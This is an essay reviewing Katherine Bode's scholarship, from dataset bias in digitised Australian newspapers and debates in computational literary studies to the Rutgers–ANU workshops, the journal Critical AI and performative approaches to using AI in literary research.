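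Bode's next essay on the subject, *Why You Can’t Model Away Bias* (2020), addresses a broader disagreement by dividing quantitative literary studies into a "scholarly" and a "statistical" approach. Scholars who take the first approach insist on examining where a dataset came from before they model it. As the title suggests, Bode doesn't believe a statistical model can make up for skipping this step.

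In *A World of Fiction*, Bode discusses a group at the Stanford Literary Lab that tried to correct for the biases of digital collections by drawing a random sample from printed bibliographies. She argues that the sample has the same gaps as the digital collections, because both they and the bibliographies derive mainly from the holdings of large university libraries. The same objection applies to her own 2008 plan to check one dataset against another.

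Ted Underwood, a literary scholar who models large collections of English-language fiction and poetry, holds that researchers always work with samples and should judge a sample by whether it suits their question. In a blog post that Bode quotes, he called the popular idea that distant readers analyse a database of everything "malarkey". Underwood released word counts for some 178,000 volumes from HathiTrust, a digital library drawn mostly from large American libraries, and warned that the whole set "may or may not represent the sample you need". An essay in Startwords later discussed the bias of HathiTrust's collection alongside that of the text used to train LLMs.

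Underwood's work with Jordan Sellers shows that a useful comparison does not need every poem ever published. They compared the vocabulary of 360 books of poetry reviewed in prominent British and American periodicals between 1820 and 1919 with that of 360 other books chosen at random from HathiTrust. Their model could distinguish the two groups, and the results indicated that standards of literary prestige developed gradually over the nineteenth century, whereas critics had assumed a sudden change at its end. Underwood and Sellers also released their data and code, and noted that the model was more accurate for American poetry because of where the books came from. Bode rates their study above the others in her survey.

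The two sides are therefore closer than the title of the 2020 essay implies, but they still disagree about whether to quantify the uncertainty. Bode sees little use in doing so, because the effects of a collection's history are "difficult to qualify, let alone to quantify". This goes too far, since her own estimate that Trove holds 28% of the newspapers is one such number, and a statistician could use the figures for each colony to give Tasmanian papers less weight and Victorian ones more. Her argument is much stronger for the lost supplements, because no weighting can recover stories that the libraries threw away.

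## From literary data to AI: essays, workshops and the journal Critical AI

By 2019 Bode had spent more than a decade arguing about how to build a literary dataset. The fellowship in Berlin at the end of that year gave her time for a more theoretical question about how human reading relates to computer modelling. The project, which Temporal Communities lists as "Literary Apparatuses: Reading and Computing", brought together two recent movements in literary studies, postcritique and the turn to computational models. Supporters of postcritique want critics to spend less effort exposing what a text hides and more on what happens when people read. The turn to computational models has brought arguments about whether the data are representative. Bode wanted to know whether ideas about reading could improve the way scholars build data, and whether digital texts might reveal literary phenomena larger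 than any one text or reader.

The project description does not mention AI. That came two years later, through a series of workshops.

### The Rutgers–ANU workshops

Bode organised the workshops with Baden Pailthorpe, from the ANU's School of Art and Design, and Lauren Goodlad, a professor of English at Rutgers University in New Jersey. The US National Endowment for the Humanities and Rutgers Global sponsored the workshops, according to Critical AI's *Academic Year 2021-22 Events*. "Ethics of Data Curation" had six meetings between October and December 2021, and "Data Ontologies" had seven between February and May 2022. All the meetings were on Zoom and free to the public.

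Bode led the opening session on 7 October 2021 with Matthew Stone, a computer scientist at Rutgers. The reading was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They warned that LLMs reproduce the biases of the text they learn from, use a lot of energy, and string words together by probability without understanding what they mean. Goodlad wrote up the session for the workshop blog.

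One example from the paper resembles the problems Bode had met in Trove. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus tried to clean this huge collection of web text by removing every document that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Klein explains in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?* that this also removed discussions of those words, including criticism of them and writing by people who wanted to reclaim them. Australian libraries had similarly lost much newspaper fiction by not keeping the supplements. In both cases, a routine decision removed a kind of writing, and nobody could detect the loss from the surviving text alone.

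The organisers' shared position was more combative than anything in Bode's books. Critical AI, the Rutgers initiative that hosted the workshops, used its announcement of the autumn series to object to models trained on text "scraped" from the internet. It complained that such text underrepresented women, people of colour and people in the developing world, and that training ever-larger models cost millions of dollars and emitted tons of carbon. It also said it was a mistake to believe that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 understood language, and "misguided haste" to treat such models as the foundation of all future AI.

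The last complaint was wrong if read as a forecast, since LLMs became the foundation of the leading AI systems, but it may still have been good advice. Far more capable models have replaced GPT-3, and a judgment about GPT-3 doesn't settle what the newer models understand. The complaint about missing people holds up better because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

Later sessions dealt with ownership, labour and corporate power. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen discussed whether data should count as property. Another group read Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work*, on the hidden workers who keep automated systems running. Pailthorpe presented the Tracker Data Project, an installation he had made with Angie Abdilla and the former footballer Adam Goodes. The optional reading was about whether the monitoring of professional athletes had gone too far. In March 2022 Bode helped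 lead a second discussion, on *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Smith argues that computers are good at "reckoning", or calculation, but lack the judgment that comes from caring whether one's account of the world is true.

Two weeks later Bender spoke about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Martin (2022) summarised the talk in *AI off the Rails*. A benchmark combines a dataset with a score, and it may not measure what its users think it does. Bender and her co-authors compared supposedly general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms have arbitrary labels, and it has a door to the outside to "include" whatever is missing.

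Martin, who directs Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, came away uneasy because the humanities had no common response to LLMs. At a Princeton event the previous October, Underwood had been excited about interpreting the models' output, while Lauren Klein, in Martin's metaphor, wanted to blow up the railway tracks and rethink train travel. Martin also wrote about the "continuing narrowness and rigidity" of AI systems, and thought it especially unlikely that a machine good at chess would also write a poem. That part of the argument no longer holds, because general-purpose models now do many unrelated tasks, including writing poems, but a test can still fail to measure the ability it is named for, however good the model is.

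### What critics and defenders of computation share

In *What's the Matter with Computational Literary Studies?*, Bode (2023) tried to explain why literary scholars had not persuaded one another after a decade of arguing about computation.

The best-known attack was a 2019 article by Nan Z. Da, who checked a number of CLS studies for technical and logical errors. Da concluded that only their obvious findings were robust. Stanley Fish, a veteran literary theorist, supported her and said he did not need to follow the statistics because he knew "in advance that they will fail". Defenders usually replied that computation and interpretation can each contribute something, and that the interesting work happens between them.

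Bode argues that the two sides agree, without noticing, on the main point, that computation is separate from literature. The critics therefore see "computational literary studies" as a contradiction in terms, while the defenders see it as a bridge between the two. Bode traces the assumption to Cartesian dualism, the idea that mind and matter are different kinds of thing, which puts texts, readers and meaning on one side and machines and numbers on the other. She says scholars who think this way can neither criticise crude uses of computation effectively nor study how computation is changing texts and readers.

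Her alternative is a "performative" CLS, which holds that methods of measurement help to make the thing they measure as well as represent it. A scholar who accepts this asks what a particular method does to the texts and readers it deals with, instead of whether computers belong in literary studies.

The argument has become easier to accept since 2023. When a novelist drafts a chapter with an LLM, computation is part of how the text was made, so a critic can't treat it as only a way of analysing the text afterward. The argument is weaker as an answer to Da, because a study that uses the wrong statistical test has an unreliable result whatever one's view of Cartesian philosophy. Bode's diagnosis also applies to some of her own earlier work, since *Reading by Numbers* defended counting by arguing that it and close reading serve different purposes.

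Barrett (2025), in *Unjust Readings*, takes up Bode's argument against Da and Fish and illustrates it by counting the words in Fish's reply. Of the 630 words, 280 are about Fish's lack of expertise and 84 are quotations from Da, leaving 266 for the argument. Barrett admits that the exercise is banal, but to do it properly he would have to decide what counts as argument and whether a quotation can be part of one. The count depends on a category that the person counting had to define, which is a modest version of Bode's point. However, Barrett also praises digital scholars for working in the "gap" between the computational and the literary, whereas Bode wants to get rid of that gap.

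A companion essay, *Doing (Computational) Literary Studies* (2023), extends the claim to the whole discipline. Bode argues that all literary scholars "enact the phenomena they investigate by writing with writing". A critic interprets a novel by writing more text, and that interpretation becomes part of what later readers study. Someone who builds a model of a thousand novels does the same with code and data. In Bode's view, computational literary studies has always been performative, but its practitioners have denied it. She puts "computational" in brackets to refer to work that acknowledges this.

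Bode begins the essay by recalling how she found as a student that essay questions had no single correct answer and that "multiple good readings were possible". She spends the rest of the essay defending the same openness for computational work. That openness is appealing, but "good readings" implies that there are also bad ones, and scholars need some way to tell them apart.

The essay almost certainly belongs to the same special issue of *New Literary History* as *Culture, Theory, Data*, an introduction that takes a less demanding position. *Culture, Theory, Data* accepts that people construct every number in a table, and argues that the numbers become data when somebody provisionally accepts them as given for a particular argument. This position is compatible with most of Bode's criticism of careless datasets and does not require giving up the idea of representation.

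### Does measuring something create it?

In *Critical Modelling and Measurement* (2024), a short piece for the Berlin cluster, Bode explains her objection to representation. She divides earlier CLS into two approaches. Positivists measured past literature and treated the result as a more or less transparent picture of what happened. Their successors treat a model as one scholar's perspective, which improves as the scholar revises it. Bode took much the same approach as this second group in *Reading by Numbers*. She now thinks both approaches rest on the mistaken assumption that representing an object does not change it. In her view, the second only replaces one all-seeing observer with "many little gods".

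She draws support from the philosopher Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira, who argues that nobody has explained what makes a model represent anything. Resemblance alone can't explain it, because a city and its map resemble each other, yet nobody thinks the city represents the map. The maker's intention doesn't explain it either, because intending a map to show Canberra does not make the map accurate. Sanches de Oliveira concludes that philosophers should look at what scientists do with models instead of searching for a special relation between model and world.

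Bode's main example is blood pressure, which she borrows from Fotis Jannidis, a scholar of computational literary studies. A nurse can measure it by listening to the artery through a stethoscope, or a machine can measure the oscillations of pressure in a cuff. Jannidis says that each method captures one aspect of a complex phenomenon, as two models of a literary genre might. Bode instead describes the methods as different ways of "enacting or creating bodies, and populations, that have blood pressure", and rejects the idea that they measure one thing that already exists in the body. She also cites histories of standard lengths carved into medieval buildings, which helped to create commerce, and of mortality tables, which helped to create public health.

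The historical examples are more convincing. A market works differently once everybody uses the same length of cloth, and a government with mortality tables can do things to a population that it couldn't do before. Blood pressure is a harder case. Doctors created "hypertension" as a diagnosis and have moved its threshold more than once, but blood pushed against artery walls long before anyone owned a cuff. The two methods can also disagree, and then it makes sense to ask which is closer to the pressure in the artery.

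The same difficulty affects Bode's work on newspapers. Her estimate of how many of them Trove held depends on what she decided to count, but printers produced the missing papers whether or not anybody counted them. If the newspapers did not exist apart from the measurement, it would be hard to say what Trove was missing.

Bode answers that a good measure is one that a community of scholars can understand and use, and that the community forms partly around the measure. This explains why researchers in a field come to trust certain methods, but not how they could find out that they were all wrong.

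### *Critical AI* and "Data Worlds"

The workshops led to the journal *Critical AI*, which is based at Rutgers' Center for Cultural Analysis, with Goodlad as editor in chief. The journal belongs to critical AI studies, research largely from the humanities and social sciences that examines the assumptions, data, labour and power behind AI systems.

Bode and Goodlad edited the first issue, "Data Worlds" (2023), and co-wrote its introductory essay. Much of the issue came from the workshops, as the contents listed in Rutgers' *Critical AI* announcement show. Newfield, who had led the session on Smith's book with Bode, contributed a call for "epistemic equality", roughly the idea that no discipline's way of knowing should automatically outrank another's. The artist Sam Lavigne, another workshop guest, wrote a manifesto on "scrapism", the practice of making art from data collected off the web.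 The issue also included an interview with Sasha Costanza-Chock, who argues that the people a technology affects should help design it. Elsewhere in the first volume, *Thick Description for Critical AI* (2023) returned to another workshop reading, Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy's critique of how markets use personal data. McKelvey et al. (2024) cited Bode and Goodlad among a handful of works on critical AI studies in their introduction to a special issue on AI and its publics.

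Bode is an associate editor of the journal, responsible for digital humanities and data curation, according to Duke University Press' *Critical AI* page. Bender, Stone and Pailthorpe are also associate editors. The journal, now in its fourth volume, aims to support "accountable technology in the public interest" and to reach policy makers and technologists as well as academics. It rejects work that an LLM has substantially written, and authors must disclose and cite any use of one. The journal's policy makes authors responsible for their texts, which fits well with Bode's demand that the makers of a dataset explain their decisions.

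### Literary research with AI

Bode's most direct treatment of AI is *Computational literary studies and AI* (2025), a nine-page chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of AI and Literature* written with her ANU colleague Charlotte Bradley. Bode and Bradley begin by pointing out that nearly all literary scholars now probably use AI in their research, whether or not they think of themselves as computational. Scholars in computational literary studies have been more explicit about it. But the field's main approaches work in what Bode and Bradley call a "discovery mode", which treats the tools as instruments for representing literature.

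They propose a performative mode instead, drawing on the media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun and the geographer Louise Amoore, whose *Cloud Ethics* was on the workshop reading list. Suppose a scholar uses an LLM to find every suspenseful passage in a thousand novels. In discovery mode, the scholar checks the answers against human judgments and reports the error rate. In performative mode, the scholar would also ask where the model's criteria for suspense came from, whose judgments they reflect, and how criticism would change if everyone adopted them. These questions are worth asking, though the scholar would still need to know the error rate.

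Klein had considered a more drastic response, refusing to use LLMs at all. In an essay that cites Bode on the politics of digitisation, she asked whether the models are too compromised for humanities scholars. She had no definitive answer, but she thought refusal could be productive. She also worried that MacBERTh, a language model trained on English texts from 1450 to 1950, covers a far longer span than any period a literary historian would recognise. Bode's newspaper dataset was useful because it belonged to one place and time, and an LLM trained on five centuries of text lacks that advantage. Bode and Bradley assume that scholars are already entangled with AI systems, so they focus on using them responsibly.

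Bode's argument is about research. Her 2024 essay and the abstracts of the 2023 and 2025 pieces do not discuss AI safety, alignment, extinction risk or regulation. Several of her fellow editors have strong public views on these subjects, but working with them on the journal is not evidence that she shares those views.

### Does critical AI studies have a method?

Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) complain in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* that the field has no method of its own and has merely carried over those of older disciplines. Both work in the field and include themselves in the criticism. They do not mention Bode.

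Offert and Dhaliwal mainly criticize the habit of judging a model by a single bad answer. Critics of image generators, for example, often pointed to hands with too many fingers, but their critiques no longer held once developers fixed the fault. Because a system can give different answers to the same prompt, critics need to look at many answers. Offert and Dhaliwal also dislike the phrase "black box", because it encourages critics to study only what goes in and what comes out. Developers build new models from the parts and ideas of older ones, so a model has a history that scholars can trace. They also think critics too often treat an AI system as a fixed stack of components, in which one failure exposes a fault in the whole structure. They would rather study "pipelines", the changing flows of data and processing through which a system works.

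Bode's earlier research withstands this criticism rather well. She worked with thousands of titles, and tracing how a newspaper story became a database record is very close to studying a pipeline. Her recent theory is more vulnerable. She takes much of it from Karen Barad and science studies, so the charge of borrowing applies, and it offers little practical instruction. The 2024 essay ends by comparing measurement to an anteater's snout, which explores the anthill from inside without picturing it. The image is memorable, but it won't help a scholar decide when to discard a measurement.

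The obvious next step would be to do for an LLM's training data what Bode did for Trove. Computer scientists Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues made a start in 2021 by documenting the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, and their paper was among the suggested readings for Bode's first workshop. They could do this because the corpus was available to study. A literary scholar doing the same for a leading commercial model would need the company's cooperation and would face far more text than anyone could check by hand.

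Offert and Dhaliwal want the humanities to be more open to technical fields, whereas *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) ends by urging scholars to resist the "extraction" of humanities research by computer science. Other scholars are planning a field guide to methods, according to conference notes from July 2026, *session on critical AI practices at the digital conference* (2026). One proposed entry would use apps, their documentation and developers' software kits as evidence of how companies package and govern AI. At the same session, Sal Hagen described repurposing a model's operations to expose its "cracks and glitches" and presented a project that turns the timing of language models into sound.
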